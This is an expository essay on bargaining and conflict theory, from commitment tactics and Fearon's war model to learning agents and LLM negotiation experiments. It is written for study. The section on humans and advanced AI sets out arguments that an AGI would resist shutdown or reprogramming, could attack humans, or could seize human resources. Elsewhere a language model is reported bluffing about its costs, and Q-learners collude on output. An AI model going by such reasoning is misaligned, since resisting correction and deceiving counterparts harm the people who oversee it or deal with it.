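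Agents can also choose not to learn of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob could commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping she will adapt to it. If she closes the channel through which she would learn of his commitment, and he knows she has closed it, he has less reason to commit. Schelling also noted that a bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter him. DiGiovanni points out that the tactic is risky, because Bob can close his channel too.

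The agents may misjudge each other's commitments before *T*, so DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they reach an equilibrium. An agent that waits to learn the other's demand loses the chance to influence it, so both have a reason to commit while they are still guessing. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni also argues that some common ways of thinking about bargaining are confused.

Wrong guesses about whether the other agent will lock can greatly change the outcome. In the 70-hour game, an agent should lock if it thinks the chance that the other will lock is below 40%. If both agents put that chance at 30%, both lock and the talks always fail, whereas if both put it at 50%, neither locks and they get 50 hours each. Every agent here chooses reasonably given its beliefs, but the more pessimistic pair does better. The equilibrium failure rate of 16% assumes that the agents' beliefs are correct.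 To predict how often talks fail, we would need to know how the agents form those beliefs.

The model is deliberately simple. It has only two agents, so it doesn't explicitly include reputation, and it assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information.

### Never giving in to threats

If B always refuses threats and A knows this, A has nothing to gain by making one. Suppose A is bound to carry out its earlier threat to corrupt B's data. If B gives in, A's share rises from 50 hours to 65, but if B refuses, A ends up at −5 and B at −35. The threat is so risky that it is worth making only if A thinks B is more than 79% likely to give in. B can therefore deter A by refusing just 22% of threats, as long as A knows this.

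B loses 70 more hours by refusing a threat than by giving in, while each threat it deters saves it only 15. If every opponent would threaten B when its policy is to give in, always refusing is better for B only if fewer than about 18% of them would still threaten it.

Some opponents may not know about the policy, and others may have already committed to a threat. Schelling advised showing obstinacy before the other side commits, since afterwards it only ensures that both sides lose. An opponent could also decide always to ignore its victims' policies, just as B ignores threats, and the two would then be in a commitment race. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer that the threatener not carry it out. However, Schelling notes that they may be unable to agree on how to release the threatener from its commitment, because different ways lead to different outcomes.

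B must also decide what counts as a threat. Suppose A locks in a demand for 70 hours but doesn't threaten to attack. If B refuses, B gets its fallback of zero, so A hasn't left B worse off than it would have been without talks. If B's policy covers only threats to push it below its fallback, B will accept the remaining 30 hours, and would accept even 1. If the policy also covers locked-in demands like this one, B needs a limit on how much A can demand. A demand for 60 hours matches Nash's solution if A has a fallback of 20, but exceeds it by 10 hours if A's fallback is zero, and B may not know A's fallback.

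B could discourage hard offers without always refusing them. If it accepts a locked demand for 70 hours only 70% of the time, A can expect 49 hours from locking, which is less than the 50 it would get otherwise. But B then loses the deal 30% of the time against any agent that locks its demand anyway.

Even the fallback can be disputed. Suppose A has been giving B 20 free hours a week and will stop unless B accepts its terms. B may consider this a threat, while A may think it is only ending a favour.

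A commitment can also turn a threat into a warning. Once Schelling's buyer has made his bet, he is telling the truth when he says he would rather lose the house than pay more than $16,000. An agent that refused threats but heeded warnings would give in to him, and to anyone else who changed their own incentives before the talks began. To resist, it would have to consider how the other side came to have those incentives, which the agents in Kokotajlo's commitment races do not do.

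## When a side fights or imposes instead of settling

A fight uses up things that the two sides could have divided. According to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the central puzzle about war is why two sides that know this beforehand don't agree on a settlement and avoid the losses. Fearon wrote about states, but his argument applies to any two sides that can use force to resolve a dispute.

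### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and the winner of a fight would take all of it. A would win with a probability of 70%, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in the fight. A then expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and B expects 30 − 10 = 20. Both would do better than by fighting if they agreed to any deal that gives A more than 60 and less than 80. This range is 20 wide because the two sides together would use up 20 in the fight, so such a deal exists whenever fighting uses up any resources.

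A's fallback is 60 and B's is 20, so Nash's solution would give A 70. If A could make one final offer, it would get 80, and if B could, A would get 60. As with Nash's threats, the side that a fight would hurt more gets worse terms. If the harm to B from fighting rose from 10 to 25 and the odds of winning stayed the same, A could get up to 95.

Whether a side can credibly threaten to fight also depends on the present division. If A already has 65, neither side would gain by fighting, so neither can credibly threaten to. If A has only 40, it expects to gain 20 by fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, modeled this situation with B knowing A's strength and making a single offer. B does best by raising A's share to 60, which leaves B with 40, twice what it could expect from a fight. In this model, B would rather satisfy A than fight, however much it has to concede.

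Fearon argued that an explanation of war must show why states fight when the right deal would leave them better off. He thought three explanations could work in principle: private information, promises that a side would later want to break, and disputes over something indivisible. He found several popular explanations inadequate. No world government stops states from fighting, but this doesn't explain why they choose to. A state's expectation of gaining from war doesn't explain it either, because the state could gain more from the right deal.

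He found the last of these least convincing. If A and B both want to put their own prince on a throne, they could draw lots and give A a 70% chance, which would be better for both than fighting with the same odds. Powell concluded that the real obstacle is keeping such an agreement. If B lost the draw, it would have nothing but could still expect 20 from a fight.

### Hidden strength

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A strong A has a 70% chance of winning and expects 60 from fighting, while a weak A has a 40% chance and expects 30. B can make one offer. If B offers 60, A accepts either way and B keeps 40. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects only 20. If B thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer brings it 45 on average, so B makes the low offer and they fight half the time.

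A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get 60. In this example, a strong A gains nothing by proving its strength, since it can expect 60 whether it fights or gets the higher offer, so the side that lacks the information bears the whole loss.

A different procedure may not help. To prevent every fight, it would have to give A the same share whether A is strong or weak, because otherwise A would claim to be whichever type got more. A strong A would insist on at least 60, leaving B no more than 40. But if B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is weak, B expects 44 from fighting and would refuse to take part in the procedure. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes more generally that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. Even if they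 can write and enforce any contract, the best bargaining strategy may involve a calculated risk of war.

### A buyer and a seller

Hidden information can also prevent a harmless sale. Suppose a seller knows only what an item costs her and a buyer knows only what it is worth to him. Each knows the range in which the other's figure lies. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the two ranges overlap and every figure in them is possible, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

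- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and never otherwise.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to pay a subsidy.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and even procedures not yet invented. In each case, a mediator could ask the two sides for their true figures and then carry out the strategies they would have used. Neither would gain by lying, since the mediator already bluffs in the way that suits each of them best. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to study procedures in which honesty is the best strategy.

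To see why honesty is hard to achieve, suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with a cost of 40 who faces an honest buyer earns 9 on average by asking for 40 and 11.25 by asking for 50. By asking for 50, she loses sales to buyers who value the item at between 40 and 50, but she would have earned at most 5 from any of them, and buyers with higher values pay her 5 more. The buyer has the same reason to understate his value.

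A procedure could make honesty worthwhile by rewarding it, but in this example each side would have to receive, on average, the entire gain from trade. The trade produces that gain only once, so an outsider would have to add the same amount again, about 17 per meeting.

In one equilibrium of the midpoint game, the seller asks for two thirds of her cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 8⅓. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. If her cost is 40 and his value is 60, she asks for 51.7 and he offers 48.3, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 20. Even so, they obtain about 84% of the possible gains on average, and no other procedure does better in this example.

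The buyer sometimes has to refuse a seller who says her costs are high, even though she may be telling the truth. If he accepted every such claim, every seller would make one. Refusing some of them makes the claim risky for a seller who could afford to ask for less.

The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, let a person's value for the item depend on how much money they have, and found that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. Several studies they cite also show that the losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

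Language models sometimes bluff about their costs too. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4. It turned down an offer of 25, claiming that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes. The buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6 and raised its offer to 26. The seller repeated the claim and refused. This was the last turn, so refusing could no longer improve the price, and both sides got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the exchange does not establish that the seller intended to deceive.

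### When traders know each other's values

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether revealing hidden values helps, using ten language models. In their auctions, it usually made matters worse.

In each auction, separate copies of the same model played three buyers and three sellers. Each trader wanted to buy or sell one item and submitted one price without seeing the others' prices. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Each model played the same 30 markets under several conditions. In one condition, traders knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains that five of the models obtained.

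| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact figures. The auction still matched the right traders, since each model would have obtained more than 99% of the possible gains if every matched pair with something to gain had traded. But sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. As a result, many pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

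This doesn't contradict the theorem, which implies that some loss is unavoidable when values are hidden, but doesn't imply that informed traders will avoid losses under every set of rules. When traders know the exact figures, each pair in the auction is close to playing the Nash demand game. If a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 80, both gain if they name the same price anywhere in between. If the seller asks for 65 and the buyer bids 35, they get nothing. Traders who have seen only the rankings don't know that there is a total gain of 60 to compete for, so they have less reason to be greedy.

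Two other results support this explanation. Exact figures reduced trades mainly in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, which left the most room for greed. And when two copies of Grok 4.7 could respond to each other, with up to six messages about a single item, they agreed in 80% of cases if they knew only that a profitable price existed, and in every case if they knew both figures. But when they knew both figures, the side that spoke first did much better. Sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did.

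In the auctions, giving information to only one side gave that side bargaining power. In all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested this way, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they knew the exact figures, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. These shares could change if the experiment were repeated, because the confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. All the models were also set to low reasoning effort.

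### When one side will soon be stronger

Two sides with full information may still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide today and 200 later. A fight today would settle who gets all 300 and cost each side 10. A's chance of winning is 50% today but will be 90% later. B expects 140 from fighting today, which is half of the 300 minus its cost of 10.

If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole 100 today. Later, B would expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a fight, so if A names the terms then, B gets 10, for a total of at most 110. Even if B could name the terms later, A would accept no less than the 170 it could expect from fighting, which would leave B with 30, for a total of at most 130. So B fights now, although A, the side growing stronger, would have preferred peace.

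Both sides would prefer any deal that gave B between 140 and 160 of the 300 to fighting, since peace would save them 20. But A would have to give B at least 40 of the later 200, and by then A would no longer have a reason to give more than 30, so B has no reason to believe a promise of 40. Powell writes that the temporarily strong side uses its power to "lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance."

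The shift has to be large and fast to cause a war. If A's chance of winning rose only to 70%, B could count on at least 50 later, and A could offer it up to 150 in all. If A sets the later terms, B fights only when A's chance will exceed 75%. A can therefore gain from a limit on its future strength. At a cap of 75%, A could secure peace by giving B 140 and keep 160, while a war today would bring A only 140.

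Powell found the same mechanism in wars that start because attacking first is an advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and the costs are still 10 each. Either side then expects 60 from attacking first, and no division of the 100 can give both sides that much. Yet if each is equally likely to attack first, war brings each side 40 on average, so both would prefer an even split of 50 each. The mechanism also explains fights over things that are a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In the computer example, if B gives A administrator rights to settle one dispute, B will be in a worse position in the next.

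Powell thought political scientists had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years, the two sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength and determination well, but 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have made a deal easier. Powell acknowledged that Germany may still have been unsure whether Britain would stand firm, but he doubted that this explained its air offensive and invasion plans of 1940.

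### When one side is far stronger

Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100, A would win a fight with a probability of 98%, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1. A expects 97 from a fight and B expects 1, so a deal suits both only if it gives B between 1 and 3. A gains at most 2 by making a deal, so if the talks would reduce its payoff by more than that, it does better to impose an outcome.

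B can improve its position by increasing what A would lose by fighting. If B raises that loss from 1 to 15 without changing the odds of winning, A expects only 83 from a fight, and B could get up to 17. B can also make itself useful. Suppose A's loss stays at 1, B's work adds 40 to what they have to divide, and a fight would destroy that extra 40. A would still expect 97 from fighting, but they would have 140 to divide if they settled, so B could get up to 43.

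These are upper limits. If A can make a single final offer, B gets 1 in all three cases. If A and B divide the surplus equally, B gets 2 in the original case, 9 when B makes fighting worse for A, and 22 when B produces something.

B's work protects B only if A can't take the benefit of that work by force. If A could win the fight and then force B to keep working, the extra 40 would be part of the prize, and B's share would fall to between 1.8 and 3.8.

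### Humans and advanced AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. Goldstein argues that private information and broken promises are both especially likely to cause conflict between them. Humans find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret its inner workings, and the two may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI's capabilities could also jump suddenly, which would put humans in B's position when A's chance of winning was about to rise to 90%.

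Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs would lack focal points, which are obvious stopping places that help rivals agree on limits to a conflict. He proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their improvement, AI systems designed to resemble humans, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. In the models above, better measurement would make B less likely to underestimate A and offer too little, and a cap would give B less reason to attack early.

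Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under current law, an AGI would be the property of the company that made it. If the AGI shared 40% of the company's goals, the company would prefer to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AGI would have a reason to resist, since it couldn't pursue its own goals after being shut down or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The table gives an example, with the humans' payoff first.

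| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| Humans attack | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

A treaty in which humans and an AI each promised not to destroy the other wouldn't be credible, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue for the breach. Legal penalties would hardly deter the AI, since it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved, and it would make the AI better off only by making humans worse off.

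They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts can enforce an agreement to exchange computing power for a medical discovery, even if they can't enforce peace between humanity and AI. Each exchange benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future exchanges.

Suppose trade brings each side 5 a year, and each values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. All future trade is then worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to each side, which raises the value of peace from 50 to 100, and neither would give that up to get 70 by attacking. At 70% instead of 90%, trade would be worth only about 17 and peace about 67, so both would still attack. Even when trade is worth 50, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 20 by fighting back and nothing by keeping the peace. The rights therefore make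 peace possible in this example, but each side must also expect the other to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein's case for peace depends on both sides gaining more from future trade than from an attack. This gives even a much stronger AI a reason to keep its bargains when no court could force it to, but only while the gains from trade keep up with the AI's strength. If the AI in the example came to expect 150 from attacking, it would attack despite the trade. Humans who foresaw this might attack first, as B did. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, but they accept that conflict could still arise in many ways.

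Goldstein's argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about AI with broadly human capabilities. One reader, commenting on the paper's introduction, doubted that bargaining would matter much. The reader compared an AI disaster to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate, and thought that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would do little to help the ants survive. For an AI as far above us as we are above ants, the earlier example with 98% odds is a better guide, and in that example the weaker side gets very little.

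Others object that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI at some tasks, and that trade can benefit both sides even if they don't. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. A repair takes the AI 6 minutes, but writing 5 reports takes it only 3, so it saves time if it gives a person 5 reports in exchange for a repair. The person gets 5 reports for an hour's work instead of the one they could have written. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it holds however much faster the AI becomes at both tasks, as long as a repair still takes it longer than writing the reports it trades for one.

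The principle shows that the AI would gain by trading with people, but not that it would gain more by trading than by seizing what they own. In the example, each hour of human work saves the AI enough time to write 5 reports. If the AI could use the land and electricity that support one person to run another copy of itself, the copy would write 100 reports an hour. The AI would then have a reason to leave people alone only if it would lose more by taking those resources by force than it would gain from the extra 95 reports an hour.

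## How trial-and-error learners settle on a split

A program that learns by trial and error may not know what the other side wants or how strong it is, and without that knowledge it can't calculate whether a deal is better than a fight. Instead, it repeats whatever has brought it the most so far, so the split can depend on which demands happen to succeed early.

### Two Q-learners and 100 hours

Q-learning is a common rule for such programs. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total reward, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. Suppose A and B play the Nash demand game repeatedly, and each can demand 40, 50 or 60 of the 100 hours. If the situation is the pair of demands made in the last round, each agent's table has nine rows and three columns.

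After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = old entry + α × (reward + γ × best entry in the next row − old entry)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the entry, and γ is a discount factor like the ones in Rubinstein's game. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the old entry is 200. If the agent gets 50 hours and the best entry in the next row is 300, the new estimate is 50 + 0.9 × 300 = 320. The entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 212.

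If γ is zero and the agents ignore the previous round, each table shrinks to a single row of three entries. A used this simpler learning rule earlier, when it learned to ask for only 40 hours from a program that always demanded 60. Suppose both agents now use it, with a learning rate of 0.1 and every entry starting at zero. They choose at random between tied entries and experiment in 1% of rounds.

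If their first deal is 60 for A and 40 for B, A's entry for 60 rises to 6 and B's entry for 40 rises to 4. Every other entry is still zero, so both repeat their demands, and the two entries climb towards 60 and 40. When B experiments with 50 or 60, its demand nearly always conflicts with A's 60 and B gets nothing, so A permanently keeps the larger share it got by luck in that first deal.

Six pairs of demands are compatible, and each is equally likely to be the first deal. One is the even split, two are splits of 60 and 40, and the other three leave hours unclaimed. If both agents ask for 40, for example, 20 hours are left over. An agent's entry for 60 then exceeds its entry for 40 after 11 successful experiments, and the agent whose experiments happen to come sooner usually takes the spare hours.

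B could get more than 40 by repeatedly demanding 50. Once A has tried 50 often enough to value it correctly, two collisions in a row would cut A's entry for 60 to 48.6, and A would switch to 50. But B's entry for 50 is close to zero, so B rarely demands 50 twice in a row.

### Why learners may keep refusing low offers

In the ultimatum game, a learner may keep refusing offers even though it gains nothing by refusing. The economists John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson explained why in 1995. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) studies repeated play in a version where the proposer has only two possible offers, for example 50 hours or 10.

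If 60% of responders refuse 10 hours, a proposer that offers 10 averages 36 hours instead of the 50 it would get from an even split, and soon learns to stop. A responder that refuses low offers loses 10 hours each time it gets one. But once only 1% of offers are low, it loses an average of a tenth of an hour per round and has few chances to learn to accept them. High offers remain the proposers' best choice as long as more than four ninths of responders would refuse a low one. In the 1995 model, high offers can last if responders err more than proposers do, because the errors keep producing responders that refuse low offers.

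A patient learner can also find that refusing an offer earns it more in the long run. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learners took turns as proposer and responder. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the total, and the responder chose one of the same figures as the least it would accept. Each agent's only reward was its own share. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most runs ended with both agents offering and requiring half.

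The agents took about 60,000 rounds to drop the combinations that produced no deal. Early on, responders stopped demanding 80%, because that demand succeeded least often against random offers. Later, responders that had been accepting 30% sometimes held out for 50%. In some runs, the proposer raised its offer and the even split took hold. In others, the refusal brought nothing, so the responder went back to 30% and the low split took hold. Random experiments rarely changed either outcome afterward.

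The discount factor matters because refusing an offer loses a deal now for the sake of better ones later. For a responder that never changes roles and has a discount factor of 0.9, accepting 30 hours in every round is worth 300 hours, while refusing once and then getting 50 hours in every round is worth 450. With a discount factor of 0.1, accepting is worth 33 hours and refusing is worth less than 6. In the simulations, short-sighted agents almost always settled on the low split. Agents with a learning rate of 0.9 overwrote their experience so quickly that no split was stable.

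The size of the low offer mattered too. About four fifths of choices were fair when it was 25%, but the low and even splits were about equally common when it was 45%, since the responder then had little to gain by refusing. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their simulations that self-interest is enough to explain fair behaviour, but they acknowledge that only experiments with people can show whether human fairness arises in this way. Their agents also had only three offers to choose from.

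*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger population on a grid, where fairness generally rose with the weight agents gave to past experience and future reward. Rewarding fairness directly may have less predictable effects. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), Q-learners pursued both their own payoff and fairness, and responders' strategies did not shift steadily in one direction as the pressure for fairness grew. Refusal also occurs in agents that use neural networks instead of small tables. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained such networks to bargain and found that they sometimes forced fairer splits with threats that classical theory would not consider credible.

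### Equal agents, unequal shares

Equally strong learners can end up with unequal shares for reasons other than luck. In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, Kamp and Fish (2024) studied a rule called Follow the Regularized Leader, which involves no random experiments. After each round, the agent calculates what every possible strategy would have earned against the other side's actual choice. It then picks the strategy with the highest total over all past rounds, after subtracting a penalty for differing from a fixed reference strategy.

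Kamp and Fish study a one-round game in which a proposer names an offer while a responder names the least it will accept. They prove that the responder ends up with the lowest of three figures: the proposer's first offer, the responder's first threshold and the responder's reference threshold. If these are 50%, 10% and 40%, the proposer can see that 10% would have been enough, so it cuts its offer. The responder then learns that refusing 10% earns nothing, and it ends up with 10%.

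A second round, in which the responder can make a counter-offer, allows even larger differences. In one example, a firm starts by offering half of the surplus to each of two equally qualified candidates. If shares move in steps of 5%, a candidate that is initially willing to accept 5% ends up with 5%, while one that initially insists on 95% ends up with 95%. The first candidate also starts with a plan to give the firm everything in the second round, and the second with a plan to give it almost nothing. In simulations with other starting points, the agents always reached an equilibrium within 300 rounds, and the split was usually unequal.

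Kamp and Fish also show that a version of this rule has no regret, meaning that over time it does about as well per round as the best single strategy in hindsight. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares strategies against the same offers, ignoring how a higher threshold from the candidate might have changed those offers. Starting values and tie-breaking rules, which a developer may treat as technical details, determine the split in this game.

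### Learning from a sample of past demands

An unequal split between two particular learners may last indefinitely, but in a large population where agents sometimes make mistakes, some splits are easier to upset than others. The economist H. Peyton Young modeled this in 1993. Members of two groups meet in pairs and play the demand game. Each looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands and makes the demand that would have done best against it. Occasionally, someone makes an arbitrary demand instead.

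Suppose members of group A have long been getting 60 hours and members of group B 40, and everyone samples 120 past demands. If 2 of the 120 demands an A member sees are for 41, demanding 60 would succeed 118 times and bring 59 hours on average, the same as asking for 59. A B member whose sample contains 2 demands for 61 would still demand 40, because it takes 3 such demands to bring the average from demanding 40 down to 39.

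It takes fewer mistakes to make the group with the larger share concede, because that group loses more when a demand fails. When mistakes are rare, shifts that require two happen far more often than shifts that require three, so unequal splits tend to drift towards equality. With other utilities, they drift towards Nash's solution. The reasoning resembles Nash's argument from a blurred boundary, but Young's agents know nothing about each other's utilities and reason only from past demands.

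The better-informed group gets more because a few unusual demands sway a small sample more easily. If A's members sample 240 demands and B's sample 120, it takes 4 unusual demands to make A's members give way at 60 hours and still takes 3 to make B's give way at 40 hours. The two groups are equally hard to sway when A gets two thirds of the hours. Young's model leads to a weighted Nash solution in which each group's weight is proportional to its sample size. A company whose agents pool records of thousands of past deals would have this advantage over customers who remember only a few.

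In a variant of the model, each side also collects a fixed share of any hours that neither claimed. The group that collects more of these leftovers does worse in the long run, because its members lose less by asking for too little and so concede more readily.

Some agents might look one step further ahead and respond to what the other side is about to learn. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, found that this helps in some cases. But if everyone is equally well informed about past play, the long-run outcome is still Nash's solution. Reaching it may take a very long time, because an unequal split can last until enough mistakes happen to fall into the same samples.

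### The advantage of adapting slowly

Suppose A and B have each learned, against softer opponents, to demand 60 hours, and each has an entry of 60 for that demand and 40 for a demand of 40. When they meet, both demand 60 and collide. If B's learning rate is 0.1, its entry for 60 falls below 40 after 4 collisions, and B switches to demanding 40. If A's rate is 0.02, its entry for 60 is still above 55 by then and would take 21 collisions to fall below 40. A gets 60 hours because it learns more slowly from failure.

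Biologists found the same effect in species that benefit each other, such as cleaner fish and the fish they rid of parasites. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, fast evolution is an advantage when two species evolve in response to each other. But Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed in *The Red King Effect* that when the two share the gains from cooperation, the slower one is likely to get more. In a companion chapter, they compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which lets a species commit to threats as in Schelling's tactic, though the species doesn't choose to do so.

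The advantage depends on how much each side gains or loses by giving way. In one example, a group that adapts very slowly bargains with one that adapts very fast, and members of each demand either 40 or 60. The fast group adjusts while the slow group's mix of demands barely changes. If more than two thirds of the slow group demand 40, the fast group does better by demanding 60, and the slow group later has to settle for 40. Otherwise, the fast group moves to 40 and the slow group gradually moves to 60. If every starting mix in the slow group is equally likely, the slow group gets the larger share two thirds of the time.

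The same calculation for other pairs of demands shows when the effect reverses:

| The two possible demands | Chance that the slow group gets the larger share |
|---|---|
| 45 or 55 | 82% |
| 40 or 60 | 67% |
| 30 or 70 | 43% |
| 10 or 90 | 11% |

If the smaller share is less than half of the larger one, speed becomes an advantage. A demand for 90 hours is worth making even if only one opponent in nine yields, so the group that is quicker to make it usually gets the larger share. The outcome also depends on where the groups start, because the faster group is the first to back down if both begin by demanding too much and the first to ask for more if both begin by asking for little.

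*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found a similar reversal in a model where species interact in groups and one evolves eight times as fast as the other. The faster species got more at first, but the slower species got more when the model gave large enough extra rewards for cooperating, which make yielding less of a sacrifice. The number of participants also matters. A single host facing many fast-evolving partners can still get more than they do, but the faster side may get more when many individuals on each side interact. *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale, 2013) also notes that the Red King effect may disappear once more than two individuals interact.

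The reason a side is slow also matters. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) found in *The red queen and king in finite populations* that the main cause of the effect is weak selection, meaning that success has little influence on which strategies spread. Mutation rates and generation times hardly mattered. The nearest equivalent in a learning agent is probably a low learning rate, as in A's case, rather than playing less often. Veller and colleagues also found that faster evolution always helps in purely hostile interactions, such as those between hosts and parasites.

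### Two firms with unequal costs

*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) examines what learners agree on when one side is plainly stronger. It simulates two firms that sell the same product, each run by a Q-learner. Each firm chooses how much to produce, whereas research on pricing algorithms usually has firms set prices. The price falls as total output rises, so the two firms can raise it and earn more together by holding back output, without communicating.

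Martin and colleagues varied the two firms' costs per unit, from 19 for both to 1 for one firm and 37 for the other. Together, the firms produced about 40 units on average, compared with 48 under ordinary competition. Their combined profit would have been highest if the high-cost firm had shut down, but it had no reason to, because the other firm couldn't pay it to stay out.

Equal relative gains, the rule that raises each firm's profit above its fallback by the same percentage, best described the outcomes overall. Suppose the costs are 10 and 28. If the fallbacks are the profits the firms would earn by competing, 1,089 and 225, the rule gives the low-cost firm nearly five times the other's profit. Martin and colleagues also tried a harsher fallback, the most a firm can earn if its rival floods the market. Those profits are 324 and 81 here, so the ratio falls to four.

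The table shows the average squared distance between each rule's predictions and the firms' actual total profits. A smaller number means a better fit.

| Rule | Fallback | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal relative gains | Rival floods the market | 654 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Ordinary competition | 823 |
| Equal relative gains | Ordinary competition | 4,428 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Rival floods the market | 40,517 |
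| Equal profits | None | 145,750 |

These totals alone barely distinguish the top two rules, but the individual firms' profits were also close to what equal relative gains would give at every level of inequality. The comparison did not include Nash's bargaining solution. The result may also depend on what the firms control. Martin and colleagues note that in earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues, where firms set prices, the less efficient firm gained relatively more from collusion.

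The learners had to remember the last round's quantities to reach these outcomes. Without that memory, they could not punish a rival for producing more, and their profits fell to about the competitive level. In more than 60% of runs with memory, neither firm could have gained by raising its output once, and in about 15% only the low-cost firm could have. When costs were most unequal, however, the firms' total profit was about 1,800, no more than under competition.

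### Programs trained towards different compromises

Martin's firms learned by playing against each other. Companies may instead train their agents separately, so that the agents first meet after deployment. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest game, two agents each pick one of two options. If both pick the first, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both pick the second, each gets 2. If they pick different options, neither gets anything.

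An agent trained to maximise the total picks the first option, while one trained to limit inequality picks the second. Either option is a reasonable compromise, and choosing between them with a coin toss that both agents could see would maximise the Nash product. But if each agent keeps choosing by its own standard of fairness, both get nothing in every round.

Separately trained agents did well together in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared an idea of fairness and much worse when they did not. In a more complex game of collecting coins on a grid, some agents mistook the other's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

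Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable compromises instead of just one. If the other agent is following a different compromise that is also in the set, the agent picks again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its acceptable compromises. In the simplest game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no compromise in common.

However, flexible agents can be exploited, because an agent that accepts either compromise will end up following whichever one a rigid partner insists on. A company that expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to deploy a rigid one, but if two companies both do this, they again get nothing.

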